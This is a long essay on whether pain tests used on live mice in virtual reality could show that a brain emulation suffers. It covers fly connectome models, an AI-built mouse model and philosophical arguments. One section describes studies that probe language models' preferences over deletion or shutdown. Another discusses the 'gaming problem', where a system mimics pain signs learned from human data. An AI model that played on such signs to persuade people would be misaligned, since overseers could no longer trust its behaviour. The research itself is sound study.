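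Interfering with neurons would be especially useful for studying pain. Jarrin and colleagues kept live rats from avoiding a chamber by silencing cingulate neurons during formalin pain, and researchers could do the same in an emulated rat. If the emulated rat still avoided the chamber, its avoidance would have a different cause from a real rat's, even if it looked lifelike.

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) argue that people building brain emulations can't avoid compromises. For example, halving a simulation's time step typically doubles the computing it needs. Software that traces the brain's wiring also misses some connections, which could erase memories. They therefore want to test what the emulated individual can do as well as its neurons' activity. They have human emulations in mind, but missing connections could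 also make an emulated mouse forget where it was shocked.

### Flies in video games

Fruit flies are further along than mice because researchers have complete maps of their wiring. Mineault explains how such a map, called a connectome, becomes a working model. The connectome is a large table in which the entry *Aᵢⱼ* gives the number of connections from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if *j* inhibits *i*. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a very simple model of a fly brain from such a table. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. All the neurons had the same properties, and the researchers calculated the strength of each connection as

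strength = *c* × *Aᵢⱼ*

Shiu and colleagues set the constant *c* by trial and error and used the same value for the whole brain. A neuron with 30 connections to another therefore affected it three times as strongly as a neuron with 10, whatever the real strengths were. Even so, when they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis for feeding.

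The fly that Eon Systems presented in March 2026 uses the same general kind of model neuron, connected to a virtual body. According to the company, "virtual dust" makes the fly groom its antennae. The software activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, which activate neurons that carry the grooming signal to the body. The dust is therefore direct stimulation of neurons, much like the laser in the optogenetic experiments, except that it starts at the sense organ.

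Eon's fly also has a simulated visual system, but the company calls the system's activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. In the brain model, neurons that respond to looming shapes activate neurons involved in escape. If a dark disc grew above this fly, its escape neurons might fire while its body carried on as before. An experimenter who watched only the body could wrongly conclude that the fly had not detected the disc.

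On September 3, 2026, the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners released a map of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons and includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which a modeller needs to connect the brain to the legs and wings realistically.

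Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a fly in the video game Minecraft whose actions depended on a model built from the map, according to the Chinese report *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (虎嗅网, 2026). Within a week, hobbyists had also connected the map to Doom, Super Mario 64 and the rhythm game Beat Saber (Bentley, *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly*, 2026). By September 12 the Doom fly had played more than 6,000 times without winning (TweakTown, *Google's mapped fruit fly brain has played Doom more than 6,000 times*, 2026).

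Mineault looked for the source code of these demonstrations and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on one piece of music that it could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers either trained a flexible artificial network to choose movements from the connectome's activity or used training to adjust the connectome itself. Mineault argues that enough training of either kind makes the real wiring irrelevant.

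A fly that hardly uses its eyes is nearly in an open loop. It could not take a place-avoidance test, because it would not know where it was. Mineault considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) addresses this problem without training the wiring. In *The cyborg fly* (2026), reflexes still worked when engineered actuators moved the body, but coordination needed stand-ins.

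The videos made some viewers uneasy, and one Reddit user suggested that the virtual fly was being tortured. Mineault replies that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His technical points support the narrower conclusion that playing Beat Saber is no evidence that a virtual fly feels anything. They can't rule out that some model built from a connectome could one day feel something.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

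A full loop is not enough either. Two weeks after Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, another team released a virtual fly with the nervous system of a worm, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues describe how, as a warning, they connected the wiring of the nematode *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body and got it to walk realistically.

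| Part of the sphinx | Origin | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Body and sensors | Physics model of a fly | The sensors measure the state of the body and feed the worm's sensory neurons |
| Wiring | Map of a worm's nervous system | Carries the signals through to the worm's motor neurons |
| Output network | Artificial network, trained for this task | Converts the motor neurons' activity into commands for the legs |
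| Target movements | Recordings of real flies walking | Give the training something to imitate |

As a leg moves, the signals from the body's sensors to the worm's neurons change. Activity spreads through the worm's wiring to its motor neurons, and the output network uses their activity to choose the next leg movement, which changes the sensor signals again. Brunton and colleagues trained the output network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. The score depended on how closely the legs followed the recorded steps.

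The worm's wiring can't have encoded how to walk, because *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and no legs, and it moves by bending its body. The ability to walk must have come from the training, which used recordings of real flies as the model to copy. The worm's neurons probably only had to pass along enough information about the legs for the output network to determine which part of the step came next. Their activity rose and fell in time with the steps because the signals from the legs were rhythmic, not because the worm's nervous system generated a walking rhythm.

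Researchers can't learn anything about worms from the sphinx, because a worm's neurons never receive signals from a fly's joints. They also can't learn how a fly's nervous system controls walking, because the sphinx doesn't contain one. Brunton and colleagues trained the network to match a real fly closely, so the match is not independent evidence of anything. *eLife* rated the evidence for their basic point as solid but asked for more extensive analyses and a better description of the methods.

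Wiring can still matter in models other than the sphinx. In Shiu and colleagues' model, the fly's own connections supplied the path from the taste of sugar to the feeding neuron, without a trained network. To find out how much the wiring contributes in a given model, a researcher could scramble it, repeat the training and see whether the behaviour gets worse. If the simulated animal behaves just as well, its behaviour comes from the training rather than the original wiring.

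A pain test would need the same control. Suppose someone gave the sphinx a sensor for its location and trained the output network to keep the body out of one corner. The sphinx would probably learn to avoid the corner, and it might even hesitate at the edge if the training recordings came from flies that hesitated. An observer couldn't tell from this behaviour that the worm's wiring was unchanged.

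### A mouse model built in three nights

In early December 2026, Exin Therapeutics announced that the AI model Claude Opus 5 had built a "digital twin" of a live mouse. Exin is a San Francisco startup that uses AI and mouse experiments to look for treatments for epilepsy and other brain disorders (Y Combinator's *Exin Therapeutics*). Its chief executive, Gabriel Ocana-Santero, published the results on X. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) Russian-language article, *Claude Opus 5 взялся за клонирование живого мозга. Хватило 25 часов*.

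The mouse was in a virtual-reality chamber with four screens and a sound system. Claude received recordings of the electrical activity of the mouse's brain and muscles, along with data from a motion sensor and a camera. Claude chose which images and sounds to present, within limits Exin had set. For example, it could not use rapid flashes, which can cause seizures. Exin did not give Claude an experimental plan or tell it what kind of model to build.

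Before each series of trials, Claude used its model to predict how the mouse would react. It ran the trials, compared the results with the prediction, corrected the model and planned the next series. Over three nights it had 25 hours with the equipment. On the third night it ran 2,185 trials and retrained the model 12 times. If that night took a third of the total time, it ran a trial roughly every 14 seconds.

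Exin tested the model on 390 trials that Claude had not used to build it:

| Predicted | Correlation with the real mouse |
|---|---|
| How often the mouse startled | 0.95 |
| How often it woke up | 0.91 |
| How often it started moving | 0.78 |

The correlation of 0.95 measures how closely the predicted probabilities rise and fall with the observed frequencies. As Antipov points out, it does not mean that the model predicted 95 percent of reactions correctly. Suppose three sounds startle a mouse on 80, 40 and 0 percent of trials, and a model predicts 40, 20 and 0 percent. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model predicts only half as many startles as occur. Even exactly the right percentages would not show on which trials the middle sound would startle the mouse.

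Claude's model often underestimated how strongly the mouse reacted. It handled sounds much better than images and had trouble with individual trials and unfamiliar stimuli. 新智元's *Claude开始克隆大脑了！三夜造出“数字鼠”，黑客帝国既视感* (2026) gives correlations for signal strength of 0.93 for neck muscle activity, 0.88 for movement and 0.73 for brain activity. The model reproduced the general mix of brain waves during sleep and waking fairly well, but was worse at predicting how they changed in response to a stimulus.

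The experiment used only one mouse, and it may not have been typical. According to IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026), an AI agent had injected a gene therapy into the same mouse's brain in October. The mouse had probably also got used to some of the thousands of sounds and images presented to it, as Isaacson and colleagues' mice quickly did to a looming shape. If so, the model represents a mouse that startles less than it did on the first night.

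In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, this is a simulation, not an emulation. Claude had no map of the mouse's wiring, and its brain recordings combined the activity of very large numbers of neurons. The model can predict that a bang will startle the mouse without containing anything that works like the mouse's startle circuit. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, describes an AI model of the mouse visual cortex that is closer to the brain because it predicts how neurons respond to images. But that model also learned from recorded responses, and it covers only that part of the brain.

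Claude's procedure may prove more useful for pain tests than the model it produced. An AI that keeps choosing new stimuli, predicting the response and checking the prediction against a live mouse could find situations where an emulation goes wrong much faster than a person could. To test avoidance, it could predict which of two virtual corridors the mouse would avoid after a mild air puff. The best test cases would be those where a simple rule and a detailed emulation predict different behaviour, because both could score well on easy cases.

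### Sandberg's precaution

None of these models is a good candidate for suffering, but a mouse emulation might be. *Ethics of brain emulations*, a 2014 paper by the philosopher Anders Sandberg, argues that people should treat emulated animals as if they could suffer like the originals. The publisher's summary, *Can software suffer?* (2014), quotes the reason for taking this possibility seriously, which is that a successful emulation would have "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain". If that structure is what makes a mouse able to suffer, the emulation could suffer too.

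In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg predicted that people would disagree about whether software can suffer and would have no easy way to prove it. He doesn't claim to know the answer himself, and he therefore recommended a "better safe than sorry" approach. Little is lost by treating an emulated mouse gently if it feels nothing, but hurting one that does feel would be wrong. He suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

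He also argued that pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one's. This argument is about the person pinching, so it would apply even if the mouse felt nothing. It is weaker against a researcher trying to find out whether emulated mice need protection.

In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015), the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch argue that a computer could faithfully simulate a human brain and experience next to nothing. They base this on integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. The parts of an ordinary computer affect one another very differently from the way neurons do, whatever program it is running. Their argument would also apply to an emulated mouse, even if it avoided every place that a real mouse avoids.

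Virtual painkillers are unnecessary if Tononi and Koch are right, but their theory is heavily disputed, and Sandberg's precaution applies as long as there is a reasonable chance that they are wrong. In practice, it is difficult to decide which models the precaution should cover. Sandberg once wondered whether he was killing something when he switched off a small neural network, then decided that it was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he stepped on every day. The digital sphinx and Claude's mouse model are also easy to exclude, because neither reproduces the causal structure of the animal it resembles. A partial mouse emulation would be harder to judge, because nobody knows which biological details matter.

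The precaution also interferes with a pain test. An emulated mouse on effective virtual painkillers would have no pain to avoid, and testing one without pain systems would not show whether an ordinary emulation can suffer. A researcher would have to accept some risk of hurting the mouse, but could keep that risk small by starting with the mildest punisher. Phua and colleagues' experiment on hungry mice suggests that a trade-off test may not need a severe shock.

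## Does a test that works in virtual reality stay valid in an emulation?

Experimenters have replaced a live rodent's surroundings, the stimulus used to punish it, or both, and the animals have mostly kept treating some places as good and others as bad. The table compares the main experiments with a test on an emulated mouse.

| Experiment | Simulated parts | What the animals did | Match with freely moving animals |
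|---|---|---|---|
| Formalin in a three-compartment box, Yi and colleagues | None | Avoided the formalin compartment a day later | These rats moved freely |
| Water on a virtual track, Sato and colleagues | Surroundings | Learned to stop at the rewarded place | Needed the hippocampus, as free animals do |
| Tail shocks in a virtual corridor, Krishnan and colleagues | Surroundings | Froze more in the shocked corridor | Same kind of fear, but in one version it faded much faster |
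| Air puffs in a striped zone, Judák and colleagues | Surroundings | Sped up before the first puff was due | No comparison |
| A diving sphere, Pinke and colleagues | Surroundings and threat | Froze, often after running away | Similar with goggles, no reaction with monitors |
| Laser stimulation in a box, Bowen and colleagues | Punisher | Avoided the laser compartment, in one group even a day later | These mice moved freely |
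| Laser stimulation on a wheel, Gordon-Fennell and colleagues | Punisher, and tones in place of chambers | Turned the wheel away from the laser half | Similar in the same mice, but a sizeable difference is possible |
| Any pain test on an emulated mouse | All five | Nobody has run one | Unknown |

In all the experiments on live animals, the needs, body and brain were real. Nobody appears to have combined a virtual place with an artificial punisher and then tested the animal on a later day with the punisher off, so the evidence is incomplete even for what live mice could test.

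### Five steps from a live mouse to an emulated one

To use these experiments as a precedent for testing emulations, someone would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. When a live mouse avoids a place where something happened to it, this is evidence that it was in a bad state there.
2. It is still evidence when the place is virtual.
3. It is still evidence when the experimenter writes the punisher directly into the brain.
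4. It is still evidence when the mouse has simulated needs and a simulated body.
5. It is still evidence when the brain is simulated too.

Experiments with painkillers and cingulate damage give good support for treating avoidance as a sign of pain in an ordinary live mouse. But that inference also relies on what people already know about mice. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) explain that a trade-off makes sentience more plausible in an animal partly because animals are alive, evolved and have nervous systems. They find the inference most convincing for rats, which have a midbrain and a cortex as humans do, and less convincing for bees. An emulated mouse would have the layout of a mouse's brain without the living tissue, so it is unclear how much of the support would carry over.

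Using a virtual place weakens the argument little, because a real shock hurts a mouse whatever is on the screen. However, the mouse could suffer without the test detecting it. The tail-shock experiments make this less of a concern, though the mice may have shown fear only because the tail-coat reminded them of the shock. No one has yet run the standard test with two virtual rooms.

The evidence for artificial punishers is also fairly good. Some of Bowen and colleagues' mice avoided a compartment a day after receiving laser stimulation there, so avoidance does not require injured tissue. But those mice may have felt sick or alarmed, so the experiment is better evidence that they were in a bad state than that they were in pain.

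There is hardly any evidence for simulated needs and bodies. A head clamp removes some balance signals and a laser bypasses the skin, but the mouse's heart, gut and hormones keep working as before. Keeling and colleagues quote Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who argued in *TIME* that all sensations result from physiological states, which a language model doesn't have. If they are right, an emulated mouse might be unable to suffer, however well its neurons worked. Researchers could at least test simulated needs in live mice by activating thirst neurons in a mouse that has drunk its fill and seeing whether it accepts as much shock for a drop of water as a thirsty mouse does.

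Experiments on live animals can't test the last step of the argument, the move to a simulated brain, which limits how much they can add. Suppose someone is 95 percent confident in each of the first four steps, given the ones before it, and 50 percent confident in the last. Their confidence in the whole argument should be 0.95⁴ × 0.5, or about 41 percent. Perfect results from live mice would raise it only to 50 percent.

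### What the functionalist reply assumes

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does. On this view, pain is the state that injury normally causes and that makes an animal withdraw, protect the wound, learn to avoid the cause and seek relief. An emulation that preserves all these causes and effects has pain, even though it is made of software rather than cells.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch reach a more cautious conclusion in an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which York University's YFile (2023) shared. They consider a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal's brain that controls a robot. If the emulation showed the same signs that had convinced people the original animal felt pain, they say, we would have good reason to take the possibility of pain seriously, and the change from carbon to silicon would not justify skipping precautions. Their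 argument supports treating the emulation carefully but does not establish that it feels anything.

Linssen and Koene go further and write that a simulated human brain with enough biophysical detail would experience sensations. But they offer no argument for this claim, because they assume that brain emulation is feasible and leave the debate about consciousness to others.

The functionalist also has to assume that the emulation preserves the causes and effects that matter for pain, and nobody knows which biological details this requires. Zanichelli and colleagues call the question unresolved, and their candidates include gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) and glial cells (brain cells that are not neurons). Glial cells may well matter, because Iqbal and colleagues linked rats' memory of an unpleasant place to noradrenaline acting on astrocytes, a kind of glial cell. An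 emulation made only of neurons could lack this mechanism and still see, walk and drink normally.

Behavioural tests can help show that an emulation is a faithful copy, though Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of them necessary but not sufficient. A functionalist can infer fidelity from the emulation's behaviour and then pain from its fidelity, but someone who rejects functionalism has no reason to accept the second inference. For example, an emulation's avoidance behaviour would not be evidence against Tononi and Koch's view, because they would expect the same behaviour from a perfect copy that felt almost nothing.

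### A simple learner that passes both tests

A program of a few lines can pass a place-avoidance test and a trade-off test. It lives in a world of two rooms, one neutral and one with a punisher, and stores a number *V* for the value of the punished room. *V* starts at zero. After each visit the program updates it:

*V* ← *V* + 0.2(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is what happened on the visit, −1 for the punisher alone. Each visit moves *V* a fifth of the way towards *r*, so after *n* visits with the same outcome

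*V* = *r*(1 − 0.8ⁿ)

After ten forced visits at *r* = −1, *V* is −0.89. The experimenter then turns the punisher off and lets the program choose between the rooms. It uses a softmax rule, a standard formula that makes the better option more likely without making it certain:

chance of choosing the punished room = 1/(1 + e^(−5*V*))

The 5 sets how sensitive the program is to differences in value, and the neutral room's value stays at zero. To turn this into a trade-off, the experimenter can put food in the punished room on every visit and add the food's value to *r*. A "painkiller" can remove four fifths of the punishment.

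| On each of the ten visits | *r* | *V* afterwards | Chance of choosing the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher alone | −1 | −0.89 | 1% |
| Punisher and food worth 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.45 | 10% |
| Punisher and food worth 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Punisher and food worth 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 90% |
| Punisher and painkiller | −0.2 | −0.18 | 29% |

Nobody thinks that the program feels pain, yet it avoids the room after the punisher is gone, and it enters the room despite the punisher if the food is good enough. Its avoidance also fades like an animal's. After five more visits to the room without the punisher, *V* shrinks to −0.29 and the program picks the room 19 percent of the time.

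A defender of the tests could reply that pain does more than steer choices. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, writes that philosophers expect a state that feels good or bad, or an unconscious state that plays the same role, to have a direction and a strength and to rise and fall with the episode that causes it. *V* has a direction and a strength, but it is a stored record, more like the belief that stubbing a toe hurts than the pain of stubbing one. Pain also motivates people to act on the feeling itself, for instance by taking a painkiller when they can't remove the cause, but the simple learner can't do this.

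A programmer could add a variable that rises and falls, and a button that lowers it, but it would still be a short program, and few people would worry about it. So testing for more behaviours doesn't fully solve the problem. When a mouse avoids a place, people can reject the explanation that it merely keeps a score for each room, because they know its brain is much like those of other animals that feel pain. With an emulation, that explanation remains possible until someone shows that the copy works as the mouse's brain does.

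### The gaming problem

The simple learner passes because the tests are easy. A more sophisticated system might pass because it has learned from examples how a creature in pain behaves. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. A system that feels nothing can use data produced by humans to mimic behaviour that persuades people it has feelings, even without intending to deceive them. Once a system can mimic a sign of pain in this way, the sign is no longer evidence that the system feels pain.

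Andrews and Birch's clearest example is a robotic patient that researchers at Imperial College London built to train doctors. The robot measures how hard a doctor presses and, when the pressure is too great, makes a pained expression modelled on how people typically respond. In a person, the same expression would be good evidence of pain. Andrews and Birch expect the problem to affect other bodily signs too, and they list place preference and motivational trade-offs among the signs researchers use for animals. Crabs and octopuses don't raise this difficulty, because they haven't learned from human data what people find convincing.

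A true emulation would mostly escape the problem too, because its behaviour would come from the copied wiring. Andrews and Birch make an exception for it for this reason. But modellers may fill gaps in their data by training the model until it behaves like the animal, as the builders of the digital sphinx did with walking. If they trained an emulated mouse on films of mice avoiding shocks, its avoidance would be little better as evidence of pain than the robot's grimace. Passing a pain test would be similarly weak evidence if a team had adjusted the emulation by hand until it passed.

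### Language models and described pain

Keeling and colleagues gave language models a text-based trade-off test. A model had to pick 1, 2 or 3, got that many points, and was told to get as many as it could. The researchers then added that picking 3 would also bring a moment of pain, rated from 1 to 10. They tested nine models, 50 times at each pain level. All nine picked 3 every time when the prompt didn't mention pain. When it did, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly picked 3 at low pain ratings and switched to a lower number once the rating passed a threshold.

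Researchers look for this pattern in animals, but the models only read about the pain. Keeling and colleagues note that a model could represent how strongly pain motivates people without being motivated by it. Some results also suggest that the models have a weak grasp of the pain scale. When the researchers described the pain's intensity in words instead of numbers, Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but not "excruciating" pain.

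Later experiments had mixed results. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced the pain with things that might matter more to an AI, such as deletion, shutdown or free time. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence produced what they count as coherent preferences. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, looked inside one model and found a pattern of activity that separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts. Adding more of the pattern shifted the model's choice between 2 and 3, so the choice depended on something internal that tracked the difference. However, a simple count of the words in the prompt also separated the two kinds of prompt fairly well.

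The closest equivalent of conditioned place avoidance is an experiment in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026). A model "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. The researchers then had the model process the finished text again. While it processed the visits to one zone, they added an activity pattern derived from passages about pleasant and unpleasant feelings. They then switched the pattern off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. In five of the seven models, a positive pattern made the model favour that zone and a negative one made the model avoid it, and both effects were stronger at higher doses. The text was the same in every condition, so the model can't have been reacting to an unpleasant description.

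Berg and Kaiser then rewrote the visits so that a person called Maya made them. In the three models they tested, the pattern shifted the model's own choice about as much as before. The value had attached to the zone, regardless of who had supposedly visited it. Avoidance in a mouse is informative because the mouse itself was in the bad state. If a system avoids places just as much when the bad experience was someone else's, its avoidance is poor evidence that it suffered.

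One of the models could also call a tool that removed the pattern, and it did so on about 35 percent of turns when the pattern was strongly negative and about 7 percent when the pattern was random. *The Pain Axis* (2026) adds a control to this kind of experiment, a relief button that secretly does nothing. A system that wants relief should keep pressing that button, but stop pressing a working one once it gets relief.

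Williams argues that the main experiments of this kind don't yet separate states that function as pleasure and pain from preferences, judgements of value, beliefs about feelings or role-play. They are also weak evidence about emulations in either direction, because a language model, unlike an emulated mouse, has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about pain.

### What a failed test would mean

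A failed test would not show that an emulated mouse feels nothing. Doctors have wrongly drawn a similar conclusion about people. According to Birch's interview with 80,000 Hours, an expert task force declared in 1994 that patients in a so-called vegetative state could not feel pain. One patient, Kate Bainbridge, later recovered and wrote about her experience without pain relief. Other patients who seemed unresponsive answered yes-or-no questions in a brain scanner by imagining playing tennis for "yes" and finding their way around their house for "no". Specialists who reviewed the original diagnoses estimated that about 40 percent were wrong.

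Live mice fail pain tests too. In Krishnan and colleagues' familiar-corridor version, 5 of the 12 mice that got the same six shocks did not freeze more in the shocked corridor. This gives a rough idea of how much to conclude from one emulated mouse that doesn't freeze more in the shocked corridor:

- If the shocks hurt it as they hurt a live mouse, the chance of this result is about 5 in 12.
- If the shocks don't hurt it, it should be as likely to freeze more in one corridor as in the other. With the same share of ties, the chance of this result is about 7 in 12.

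Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the shocks hurt the emulation should therefore lower that estimate to 5/(5 + 7), or about 42 percent, if the emulation fails the test. A pass would raise it to 58 percent. Twelve mice are too few for precise numbers, but one animal's result in this test is clearly weak evidence either way.

The experimenter would need to emulate several mice, because rerunning one emulation would not help much. Reruns would average out random variation within that mouse, but if it doesn't show its fear, it would fail the test consistently.

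An emulation could also fail the test for reasons that rarely apply to a live mouse. The modellers may have left out a chemical that place memory depends on, the artificial punisher may disrupt memory, or the display may be too poor to startle a mouse. As with live mice, failure would be stronger evidence against pain if the emulation had already learned a rewarded place on the same track. Even then, pain and reward depend on partly different circuits, so the pain circuits might still produce suffering without the normal behaviour.

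### The same track for mice and emulations

Researchers could run the test on both an emulation and live mice, using the same virtual track. Nobody appears to have published such a paired pain test, so this design is an inference from the experiments. The nearest precedent is the set of checks that Zanichelli and colleagues suggest for brain models.

A virtual track is especially suitable for comparing a live mouse with an emulation because the computer has an exact record of what the live mouse saw. It can give the emulation the same pictures with the same delay, and leave out the same balance signals. In a real box, the live mouse would also smell the floor and feel the walls, so if the emulation behaved differently, the cause might be a poor simulation of those smells and sensations. Some of this problem remains on the track, since the live mouse still feels the treadmill and the clamp.

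The experiment could go like this:

1. One team trains live mice on the track and gives the builders the results from neutral and rewarded laps.
2. A separate team punishes live mice in one of two corridors, gives some of them a painkiller, and keeps all the results sealed.
3. The builders finish the emulation and fix its settings, including the strength of its thirst.
4. The emulation runs the punished version, and the builders publish its results as predictions.
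5. The second team opens the sealed results and compares them.

Sealing the results prevents much of the gaming, because nobody can tune an emulation to match results they haven't seen. But builders who know nothing about how mice react to pain may get the pain circuits wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to give them recordings of how pain neurons respond to heat or shock, and withhold data on what the mice then did.

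Published results can't be kept secret, so the live experiments would have to be new. A good one would test whether the tail-coat or the shorter gaps between shocks made the mice's fear more consistent, which is not yet known. An emulation could predict the answer before a laboratory tests it on live mice.

The emulation should also predict where live mice behave oddly. Linssen and Koene make a similar point about people. If someone has dyslexia, a faithful emulation of that person should have it too, because the aim is to match the original and not to get a high score. Odd results are also harder to match by accident. The simple learner predicts ordinary avoidance perfectly well, but it does badly on the peculiarities of live mice:

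| Result in live mice | What the simple learner predicts |
|---|---|
| Fear lasted about one lap in one version of the tail-shock experiment and much longer in others | Avoidance fades at the same rate in all versions |
| Fear spread to the safe corridor | The neutral room stays neutral |
| Silencing a pathway from the nucleus reuniens made mice freeze far more | Nothing, because it has no such pathway |
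| Mice reacted to a virtual cliff in a headset but not on monitors | No difference, because it doesn't see |

If an emulation reproduced new results of this kind, but the simple learner and a program trained on mouse movements did not, we would have good reason to think the emulation shared the mechanisms behind a mouse's fear and avoidance. The team could also check whether silencing the cingulate cortex during the punishment has the same effect in the emulation as in a mouse.

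If the builders scanned the brain of a mouse that had already been shocked in the corridor, the emulation might start out afraid of the corridor. The mouse that supplies the brain should therefore take only the neutral and rewarded tests, and close relatives from the same inbred strain should take the punished ones. The emulation's behaviour in the punished tests can then be compared only with that of similar mice, and Krishnan and colleagues' results show how much such mice differ.

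A successful prediction would support the functionalist's assumption that the copy is faithful where pain is concerned. It would not persuade someone who thinks software can't feel, because a faithful copy would produce the same predictions whether or not it felt anything.

### The welfare cost of the paired test

This test becomes more useful as the emulation improves, but it also becomes more likely to cause pain. Sandberg advises treating emulated animals as if they could suffer. That advice would apply most strongly to an emulation that had already matched live mice on every neutral task, which is also the one experimenters would most want to test with punishment.

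Software also makes it easy to do far more harm than anyone would do to live animals. The 20 mice in the coat-on experiment received six shocks each, or 120 in all. An experimenter who ran one emulation 1,000 times, with six shocks per run, would deliver 6,000. Restoring the emulation to an earlier saved state would erase its memory of the shocks, but it would not undo any pain they had caused.

A few rules would limit the harm. The team could begin with neutral and rewarded laps and stop if the emulation fails there, since its reaction to punishment would then be hard to interpret. It could use the mildest punisher that live mice reliably avoid, and fix the number of runs in advance. That number could be small with little loss of information, because repeated runs of one emulated mouse add little after the first few. The live mice need protection too, since the design requires new shocks.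 If as many mice drop out as in the tail-shock training, well over half would go through water restriction and head-clamping without reaching the experiment.

Before starting, the team should also ask what anyone would do with the result. If people would protect the emulation whether it passed or failed, there would be little reason to shock it.
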